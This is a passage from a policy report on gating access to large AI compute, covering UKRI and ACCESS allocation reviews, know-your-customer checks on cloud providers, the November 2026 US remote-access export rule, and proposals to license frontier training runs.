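| AI open access call (2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | Fellow applicants | At least five weeks from deadline to start | Yes |

Gateway is for newcomers and for people testing code before they apply for more computing time. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a staff member gives each application a "light touch review" of the novelty of the project's use of AI, its expected outputs and its fit with government priorities. UKRI allocates the available time every two weeks and gives priority to first-time users.

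Rapid Access offers twice as much compute in half the time, but only to small and medium-sized businesses, because UKRI wants them to be able to respond quickly to the market. The larger request gets the faster review because UKRI also sorts applicants by type. The reviewer checks whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the applicant's compliance information.

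The Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, had a feasibility check. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* said that applicants should already have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they hadn't, UKRI would treat the first month of the new award as a trial and withhold the full amount until they had shown that their use of the machine was feasible and could be scaled up. UKRI's example of such proof was a project that had used at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Using that much in a month requires running about 14 GPUs continuously, which is a fair test of whether a team can run its code on a supercomputer. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* similarly requires fellowship holders to get 10,000 GPU-hours through Gateway for test runs before they start their research.

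A team could pass this check with a dangerous model as easily as with a harmless one. But the check does give UKRI a reason to pause at a known point, when the project has used only a small part of its award (one-fifteenth for a 150,000 GPU-hour project).

For the *AI open access call* (2026), UKRI asked reviewers to score applicants on their previous use of GPUs and on whether their research depended on scaling up. Successful projects run for 6 or 12 months, with usage quotas to spread the load on the machine. UKRI can also interrupt a project to make room for urgent national work.

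### Review by fellow applicants, then by lot

In distributed peer review, applicants must also review other applications. Under the rules in UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), each applicant to the Innovator route received an average of five proposals and had four weeks to score and comment on them. UKRI automatically rejected the application of anyone who missed the deadline.

Applicants who review each other's proposals could mark down their rivals, so UKRI divides the applications into two groups and gives each applicant proposals only from the other group. Each group has its own share of the compute, so a harsh score can't improve the reviewer's own chances. UKRI can also reject an applicant who consistently gives low scores without justification. The method saves staff the work of finding reviewers, and the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

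UKRI did not match Innovator proposals to reviewers by expertise. It told reviewers to expect proposals from other disciplines and said their level of expertise would reflect that of the applicants as a whole. A fusion researcher might therefore have to judge a protein-design model. This may be tolerable when reviewers are judging whether a proposal is clear and ambitious, but it is a serious weakness if they have to notice that a model could help someone make a toxin.

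UKRI has also used appointed experts. In the November version of its Innovator guidance, UKRI (2025) promised two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community, but it switched to fellow applicants the next month. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* also provided for two appointed independent panellists to review requests for between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours in the AI for Science call. The AI open access call allowed even larger requests but relied on fellow applicants to review them.

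Scrutiny in the open access call also hardly changed with the size of the request. Projects asking for 50,000 GPU-hours and 1.4 million GPU-hours faced the same four criteria and the same kind of reviewer. Almost the only difference in review was that the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), which advised reviewers to write at least 250 words on each proposal, encouraged them to write more on the largest.

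After the reviews, UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers. It serves the top tier first and draws lots if there isn't enough compute for everyone in it. If any compute is left, UKRI can draw lots among the middle tier until the budget runs out. For example, suppose one group of applicants has a budget of 4 million GPU-hours and its top-tier projects request 3 million. All of those projects would get their compute, and UKRI could draw lots among the middle tier for the remaining million. Gateway uses a similar draw.

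Partial randomisation makes sense for merit review because reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but can't reliably rank twenty good ones. It couldn't settle a question of safety, because reviewers who are unsure whether a project is dangerous need more information, which a random draw doesn't provide.

### Ethics begins at 50,000 GPU-hours

Innovator reviewers had to consider whether applicants had identified and evaluated the relevant ethical issues and explained how they would manage them. The open access call had almost the same criterion. Gateway and Rapid Access have no ethics criterion, although applicants must supply compliance information and follow UKRI's principles for trustworthy international collaboration. In its older Gateway guidance, UKRI (2025) told staff to consider any compliance concerns, but the current Gateway criteria don't include this.

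The UK programme therefore already does a little of what Heim and Anderljung proposed in 2022, because larger users must answer a question about responsible research that smaller users don't. This requirement also starts at a reasonable request size. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) describes Isambard-AI's chips as H100s, and about 70,000 GPU-hours on those would have reached the biological threshold in the revoked US executive order. A single Gateway or Rapid Access award falls well short of that, even with the extra 50% that UKRI may grant to projects that have used over 90% of their time.

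A team could still avoid the stricter review by splitting its work. UKRI lets one researcher submit any number of Gateway applications as long as each stands alone. Five awards with top-ups would provide 75,000 GPU-hours without any reviewer scoring the ethics of the work. The preference for first-time users makes this difficult in practice. Splitting a single training run would also break the stand-alone rule, but a Gateway reviewer would have to compare applications to notice.

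The ethics criterion also has a limited effect on the outcome. Reviewers give each proposal one overall star rating based on four or five criteria, including ethics. Under the 2026 guidance, a proposal can earn three stars out of five if it meets most of the criteria to an acceptable level, so a project with excellent science and a poor answer on ethics could get three stars and perhaps still enter the draw. The Innovator rules were even less clear, because UKRI listed ethics among the assessment criteria but put the "ethical assessment" in a form that reviewers did not score.

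ACCESS has no ethics criterion at any level, even though the NAIRR task force had recommended ethics review criteria for its own planned service.

The largest British requests may come from companies. Sovereign AI, the government's programme for AI start-ups, has its own route to the AIRR. The programme's *Strategic Assets* lists four criteria: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and research ambition, and a real need for compute. Applicants undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. None of the four criteria concerns safety, although the programme's priorities include next-generation models and dual-use systems. A safety review would probably have most to examine on this route.

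### Demand, awards and waiting times

Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total, or roughly a third of a million per application. The total exceeds what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, which is about 48 million GPU-hours if all 5,448 of its chips run without a break.

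UKRI had 8 million GPU-hours to award in the open access call, enough for fewer than six projects of the maximum size. The Innovator budget was 2 million GPU-hours, enough for about 13 of the largest awards. Because supply is so limited, UKRI has to turn many projects away regardless of how it judges their risks.

In one round in late 2024, ACCESS awarded 90 Maximize projects nearly 1.6 billion hours on ordinary processors and more than 4 million GPU-hours (ACCESS, 2024). The average project received 90% of what it requested, and ACCESS had capacity left over. It still kept its full review, since a panel can save computing time by catching an inefficient plan even when machines are free.

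The 90% figure covers only projects that won an award, and the 67 million GPU-hours figure covers only what applicants requested. Neither programme's figures give an acceptance rate, so it is hard to say how often the extra scrutiny stops a large project or only makes it smaller.

UKRI has shortened its targets for small requests. In November 2025 it aimed to give successful Gateway and Rapid Access applicants their compute within two months. The target is now about one month for Gateway and two weeks for Rapid Access. The open access call closed on 17 July 2026, and projects could start on 24 August at the earliest. Reviewers had three to four weeks of that time, which left UKRI only a week or two for eligibility checks, the draw and the offers. An extra review of the largest projects would have to fit into that week or two, or delay their start.

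### What a safety review would add

The hypothetical university laboratory that wants a million GPU-hours for a protein-design model could have applied to the open access call, which gave priority to medical research and engineering biology. Until now, a handful of fellow applicants, who might be physicists, would have reviewed its proposal. They would have considered whether the project was ambitious, whether the laboratory had used GPUs before, and whether it had thought about ethics. At ACCESS, the reviewers would probably have been better qualified, and they would have focused on the laboratory's code and calculations. Neither programme would have required anyone to decide whether the finished model might design toxins, or what to do if it could.

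Both programmes already collect some of the information a safety reviewer needs, including who the applicants are, how much computing time they want and what they plan to do with it. A reviewer could use the performance data in a Maximize proposal to work out the utilisation and estimate the FLOP fairly accurately. Applicants would also have to report any existing model the project builds on, any compute from other centres that will go into the same model, any hazardous abilities the model might have, and who will be able to obtain a copy.

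A star rating lets good science make up for poor safety, so reviewers would also have to record whether the project met the safety requirement separately from its score. ACCESS's separation of merit from supply is a good precedent.

A provider could save a lot of work by checking only the projects that are about to receive compute. The open access budget of 8 million GPU-hours allows at most eight awards of a million or more, 40 of 200,000 or more, or 114 of 70,000 or more. UKRI could rank the proposals and draw lots as it does now, then have specialists review the provisional winners above the chosen size before it releases any compute. If a project failed the review, UKRI could offer its share to the next one on a reserve list. This would spare unsuccessful applicants a demanding review, but reviewing the winners so late might delay the start of their projects.

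A provider would also need to hear about changes made after the award. ACCESS asks projects to explain significant departures from their plan in the final report, but the model may already exist by then. ACCESS could ask about changes to the model or its training data in the earlier progress report, and withhold the second half of the credits until the project answered. Maximize projects don't receive their compute in halves, so the largest users would need a different arrangement.

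UKRI and the universities that host its machines can already act on a bad answer. In a written reply to the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that a suspected breach of the AIRR's conditions could lead to an investigation, suspension of access or withdrawal of compute. She was asked about copyright, but the powers she described cover any breach of the conditions. UKRI could make safety commitments enforceable in the same way by writing them into the terms of an award.

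ACCESS doesn't support proprietary or confidential work, and its users must be prepared to publish their results. This rule could conflict with a safety review, because the protein-design laboratory might have to keep its model or some of its findings from the public to satisfy the reviewer. ACCESS would then need an exception that let the laboratory publish its science while withholding the parts that could help someone make a weapon.

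## Checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute

Developers who can't get time on a public supercomputer can rent chips from a cloud company. A cloud company has little need for a merit committee, because it can raise its prices or buy more chips when demand grows. Its main concern is whether the customer will pay. A know-your-customer check would add questions about who the customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do with the chips. The United States now requires a similar check for data centres abroad, to stop Chinese companies and others from renting chips they are barred from buying.

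### How a provider could hold a large order

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to identify their largest customers, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. An adjustable threshold would exempt customers who weren't developing the most advanced models. They also thought that renting out compute allowed finer control than exporting chips, because a provider can rent out a set amount and cut off access at any time, while an exporter has little control over a chip after it has shipped.

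*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, described four roles for providers: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against customers who break them. It argued that providers could do much of this without reading a customer's code or data. Providers can largely determine how much compute a job used, and whether it was training a model or running one, from information they already hold.

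Suppose a company new to the provider asks for 2,000 H100s for three weeks, or about a million GPU-hours. Under a scheme of this kind, the provider would not confirm the reservation until it had finished its checks.

A check on a customer would start with its identity and owners, and bank rules offer a model. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), US banks must identify every person who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, plus one person who controls it, and record each one's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The cut-off leaves a gap. If five partners own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the one who runs the company. A compute provider would also have to trace the company's parents, because US export rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.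 The provider can't expect much help from a government register. In August 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury agency that fights money laundering, made permanent an earlier decision to stop requiring US companies to report their owners (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

Estimating the compute is easier, since the order states the number of chips and the rental period. The provider should also count the customer's other accounts and any option to extend the rental. Otherwise, the customer could place a small order and expand it later.

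To screen the use, the provider would ask whether the customer intends to train a model or run one, what the model is for, and whether anyone else will receive the model. It could then compare the answers with the order. For example, a customer who says it will run a small chatbot but reserves 2,000 closely connected chips would need to explain the mismatch. A customer whose false answers are consistent with each other and with the order would probably pass, at least until the job begins and the provider can see how it uses the chips.

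The provider would then either tell an authority about the customer and go ahead with the rental (a report), or hold the rental until the authority decides (a referral). A sensible scheme might require a report for every order above a threshold, and a referral only when the order is much larger or the provider can't resolve a doubt about the customer. Referring every large order would delay a lot of ordinary business.

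The provider would then supply the compute, limit it or refuse. It could let the customer use 200 of the 2,000 chips while the authority decides. That would be enough to test the code, but 200 chips would take 30 weeks to deliver the full million GPU-hours. The contract would need to let the provider suspend the customer if an answer later proved false.

### The US proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed to make part of this procedure compulsory. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and the foreign resellers of their services, would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' owners. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's training run could produce a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity.

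The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, and President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added the reports on training. Commerce took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked the 2023 order. The export rule of November 2026 doesn't complete the proposal, because it amends a different set of regulations and covers chips in data centres abroad.

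Even if the rule had been finished, it would have covered only foreign customers. It would not have required an identity check on an American start-up renting the 2,000 chips.

### From chip sales to rentals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, long held that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The position mattered little until the October 2022 ban on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations.

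In October 2023 BIS extended the ban to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, but did not expressly say whether this included chips whose computing time a Chinese company would rent. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing time to the Chinese companies that could no longer buy the hardware.

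The Biden administration's last attempt at a broader system was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on conditions that depended on the country and the quantity. Close allies would have faced few limits. Companies in most other countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders would have counted towards a national limit of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the years 2025 to 2027. A data-centre operator could have bought more by meeting security requirements and getting advance approval. The rule would also have controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model, for the closed models trained with the most compute.

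This was much closer to tiered access than any other US export rule, though the conditions were mostly meant to keep chips and weights from hostile actors. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced that month, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

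In March 2026 the press reported on a draft that would have brought back tiers, with stricter conditions for larger chip exports. The draft never took effect. BIS's November rule has one compute threshold and no worldwide tiers.

Some members of Congress wanted to regulate remote access directly. A House bill would have required foreign users to get a licence before accessing controlled technology over a network, according to Bloomberg Government's January *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). In June, Lawler offered similar text, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as an amendment to a larger bill. BIS instead used its existing power over the chips.

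### The export rule of November 2026

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, too much compute to restricted companies. The licence covers the chips rather than the rental, but BIS also counts a change in how chips are used as a transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that legally imported chips can therefore come to need a licence even while they stay in the same building with the same operator. The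 owner or operator then has to apply.

"Too much" means access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 750 H100s. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule therefore still applies if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Paris. BIS had taken the same approach to chip exports in its May 2026 guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

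The operator must add up the compute at linked data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest.

The following hypothetical cases assume data centres in France that use H100s, and a supplier who knows all the facts.

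| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company rents 500 of the 5,000 chips at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| The same company rents 500 chips at one site and 300 at a linked site | 12.6 million | Yes |
| Two unrelated Chinese-owned companies rent 500 and 400 chips at one site | 14.2 million in total | Unclear |
| A French start-up rents 800 chips to train a model for a Chinese company | 12.6 million | Yes |
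| A Chinese-owned company rents 400 of the 600 chips at a small site | 6.3 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of an older control |
| An American developer rents 10,000 chips to train its own model | 158 million | No |

The case of the two unrelated companies is unclear because the rule doesn't plainly say whether an operator must combine separate restricted customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out. A cautious operator would combine them. If operators could count them separately, they could fill a large data centre with restricted customers who each rented 700 chips, which would seem to defeat the rule's purpose.

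The French start-up has no Chinese owner, but the rule also covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or supplies models to it. The data centre therefore has to ask about its customers' customers. This could be very hard for a cloud company whose customers sell AI services to thousands of businesses.

The small site falls under the older ban on chips "for an entity" in China or Macau. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS considers the ban to have always applied when a restricted company is the buyer or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS encourages companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and the earlier opinions on cloud computing give companies fair reason to be surprised.

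### What suppliers must find out

The supplier must collect information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether the data centre screens for customers owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, by people or companies in restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

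If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use and requires a licence. This presumption is probably the rule's most useful feature for anyone designing a compute gate. Without it, a supplier would do better to ask few questions, since it needs a licence only if it knows about the prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" already includes being aware that something is highly probable.

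Katten's advice to data-centre owners is similar to the procedure for the 2,000-chip order. The firm suggests screening customers and their owners, getting statements from customers about how they will use the compute, and tracking how much each group of related companies rents across linked sites. Contracts would ban resale to restricted companies and let the data centre audit, suspend or drop a customer. Before accepting a large customer with links to a restricted country, staff would have to refer the case to their superiors.

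The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. A system that also writes text or generates images doesn't qualify. The supplier has to send BIS a report naming the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. Katten warn that one passage in the preamble seems to contradict the exemption by saying that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

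A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up elsewhere. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing each transaction's parties, their ultimate parents, the kind and number of chips, and the TPP.

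### Licences and the 90-day deadline

BIS will review applications for data centres serving restricted companies case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. Most direct sales of advanced chips to restricted companies still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of a licence for renting a thousand chips than for buying them. The difference makes some sense because a provider can end a rental, but case-by-case review makes BIS's decisions hard for the provider to predict.

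Data centres that already supplied a significant amount of compute to restricted companies need a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then isn't enough. The penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which could leave a data centre unable to buy American chips. The firm also points out that this clause doesn't define a significant amount or specify how it relates to the 12 million TPP threshold.

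Ninety days is short for an operator that must identify the parent companies and customers of its own customers, calculate their compute and wait for a decision. BIS had also been taking longer to process applications, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). An operator without a licence in mid-February could cut its restricted customers' compute to below 750 H100s or stop serving them, but either would disrupt a customer halfway through a training run.

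### The certificates and tests required for sales to China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, the exporter has to meet several conditions set out in the Federal Register.

Some of these protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale won't divert chip-making capacity that would otherwise serve customers in the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 400,000 of a chip, buyers in China and Macau can receive at most 200,000 in total.

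Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The company receiving them must check its customers rigorously enough to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the sale must not break existing bans on certain users and uses. Exporters must also give BIS lists of certain remote users, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the laboratory must have its headquarters and do its testing in the country, and may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale. The laboratory checks that the chips have the technical capabilities stated in the licence application.

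BIS relies on outside testers for the hardware, but mostly on the companies' own statements about supply and customers. This is understandable, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed but can't establish who will use the chip next year. A safety review would have the same difficulty verifying an applicant's promises about a model that hasn't been trained yet. BIS's independence conditions for testers would still be worth copying, since a developer shouldn't be able to choose a tester with a stake in the result.

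### What these export rules don't check

BIS adopted the November rule because it feared that restricted countries would use large amounts of compute to develop better weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Although these fears are partly about what AI models can do, the rule relies on checks of who benefits from the compute and contains no test of the model itself.

The American developer in the table rents more than thirteen times the threshold amount and needs no licence. At 40% utilisation, its 10,000 H100s would perform more than 10^25 FLOP in about a month. The rule does not require anyone to check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or act outside its developer's control. A Chinese-owned company that rented 800 chips to forecast the weather would need a licence, because the only exempt use is recommending products and content.

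A university in Britain or the United States that rented chips for its protein-design model would also pass the checks, provided it wasn't working for a restricted company. The supplier would find out who owned the data centre's customers but wouldn't ask about toxins. The security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule also wouldn't have stopped an approved company from training a dangerous model, though they might have made one harder to steal.

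Lowering the threshold would not turn these rules into a safety gate, because it would bring more Chinese-owned companies under review without affecting domestic developers. The rules do show that a government can make suppliers trace a customer's owners, measure its compute and hold an order. A safety gate would need all of those steps, plus a requirement the model must meet and an authority competent to judge whether it does.

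### Customers who use several providers

A provider sees only the compute that it supplies. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers. Each provider sees about 11 million TPP, but the developer has about 44 million. If the developer is a restricted company, each provider may still have no reason to think it needs a licence, because the November rule combines only linked data centres. The developer could also hide its identity by renting through subsidiaries with different names.

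Splitting the work is inconvenient when the chips have to exchange results constantly, as in most large training runs. It is much easier for work that divides into independent pieces, such as generating synthetic data or running many copies of a finished model. Providers' records are therefore likely to be more complete for a single large training run at one site than for these divisible uses, which have grown in importance since 2024.

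Providers could ask customers to declare what they rent elsewhere, and make a false answer grounds for cutting them off. That would help with honest customers. For dishonest ones, the proposed solution is shared reporting, in which providers send a few facts about each large rental to one central body that adds up each customer's rentals. *Governing Through the Cloud* favours using information that doesn't reveal a customer's code or data. The number and type of chips, the rental dates and the customer's ultimate parent company would be enough to calculate the total.

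For example, a scheme might set its threshold at a million GPU-hours. Three providers report rentals of 400,000, 350,000 and 300,000 GPU-hours to companies with the same parent. The central body adds these up to 1.05 million and tells all three providers to hold further orders until the customer explains them. No provider has to learn who the others are or how much the customer rents from them.

Providers could also replace the customer's name with a code. They would all have to produce the same code for the same parent company so that the central body could match their reports. An ordinary scrambling formula wouldn't give much privacy, because anyone who knew it could apply it to a list of AI companies and find the matches. The providers would need to add a secret key that the central body didn't hold, and the body would ask for the name only when a total passed the threshold. Cryptographic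 methods could also add up the figures without revealing each one, though they would make errors harder to find.

Having providers report rentals to a central body under a code for each customer protects honest customers better than it catches dishonest ones. If one provider traces a subsidiary to its real parent and another doesn't, their reports will carry different codes and the parent's total will be too low. Providers in countries outside the scheme would not report at all. Providers would also need to report each rental before it began, because a report at the end of the month could arrive after a short training run had finished.

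BIS already collects a little of this information through monthly reports on sales to American-owned recipients in the five added countries. The reports identify the ultimate parent and the number of chips, so BIS could add up one company's purchases from several suppliers. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures describe the hardware in a data centre but don't show which customers used it. A report on rentals would leave out any chips the customer owned.

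## Approval for developers that own their compute

Customer checks don't cover companies such as Meta and Google when they train models in their own data centres, because they place no order that a provider could put on hold. Google also rents out compute, so a rule for cloud companies would leave it to review its own training runs. A developer that owned 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

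### The run, the data centre or the chips

A government that wants to review such a developer can require approval for the training run, the data centre or the purchase of chips.

A rule about training runs applies regardless of who owns the hardware, and it lets reviewers ask about the particular model. But the authority has to know that the run exists. A dishonest developer could describe a large run as several small experiments, or claim that its chips were being used to serve customers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested giving auditors of the largest data centres continuous, anonymised reports on how the chips are used. The authorities would halt an unreported run, and they might penalise the developer and the data centre.

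Data centres are easier to find. Belfield estimated that the largest training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Deciding which sites to cover is harder. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that never became law, defined a covered data centre as one capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. It would have missed a site with 10,000 H100s, which can reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would license data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second. About 100 H100s reach that speed, but would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The lower threshold would catch small clusters that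 a developer might combine, but it would also require many universities to get a licence.

A government can also restrict data centre construction. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would ban building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on federal safety review, worker protection and several other matters. Developers could still train whatever they liked in their existing data centres.

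The earliest point at which a government could refuse approval is when a developer buys chips. Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they complied with the rules on training. However, one purchase supports many runs. A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and officials reviewing the sale would know very little about the twelfth. Control over chip sales is therefore more useful as a penalty, because governments could deny the next generation of chips to a developer that breaks the rules.

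### What current laws require before training

A licensing rule makes a developer wait for the authority's answer before going ahead with a run, while a notification rule only requires the developer to tell the authority about it. The EU and the American states with laws on the most advanced models have chosen notification or public disclosure.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a general-purpose model reaches the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers calculate the compute for a large run in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and it doesn't have to stop training while the Commission considers the argument.

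Developers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These powers could keep a dangerous model off the European market, but none of them lets the Commission forbid a training run.

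California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They don't have to notify the state before a training run.

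New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state, as companies rather than for each run. Neither state law requires permission to train a model or expressly gives officials the power to stop a run. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would cost about $126 million at the rental price of $1.80 an hour, so the fine alone would hardly deter a developer determined to go ahead.

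US federal policy leaves even less room for a training licence. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Yet the same administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The government has evidently been able to stop models without a licensing law, but with one, developers could at least know beforehand what they had to show.

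### Proposals for a licence

Belfield, ControlAI and Aguirre each set out a scheme that would require developers to get permission before training. Three bills in Congress would also regulate large models, but only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require developers to get permission to build them. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. The other two are the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

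| Proposal | Trigger | Authority | Test | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Training run above 10^26 FLOP, rising over time | National regulator | Thorough risk assessment and low risk | No run, and possibly no more chips |
| ControlAI | Training run above 10^25 FLOP | New regulator built on the government's AI institute | Detailed plan for reducing risks, including shutdown | No licence to train |
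| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence combined | National regulators, later an international system | Guarantees of safety and control | No development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | New Department of AI | Safety rules the department would write | No development or release |
| Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Compliance with an evaluation programme | No release, and fines of at least $1 million a day |
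| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Department of Commerce | No approval needed, but outside assessment of the largest developers | Possible emergency suspension |

Under Belfield's scheme, companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, covering the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. Finally, regulators might have to approve each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expected this to affect five to ten companies, each with one or two such runs a year.

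ControlAI's proposed regulator would issue separate licences for training models, operating data centres and building applications on a licensed model. A board could order the shutdown of dangerous models. Some prohibitions would also apply below the compute thresholds, including one on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Taken literally, this prohibition would ban distillation and much routine use of AI to write AI software, so the regulator would need a far narrower definition. ControlAI published a British version of the proposal with the same compute thresholds.

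Aguirre would combine his approval requirement with strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. His cap on training compute differs from a licence because no safety plan would let a developer exceed it. He wants security features in the chips to help enforce the cap.

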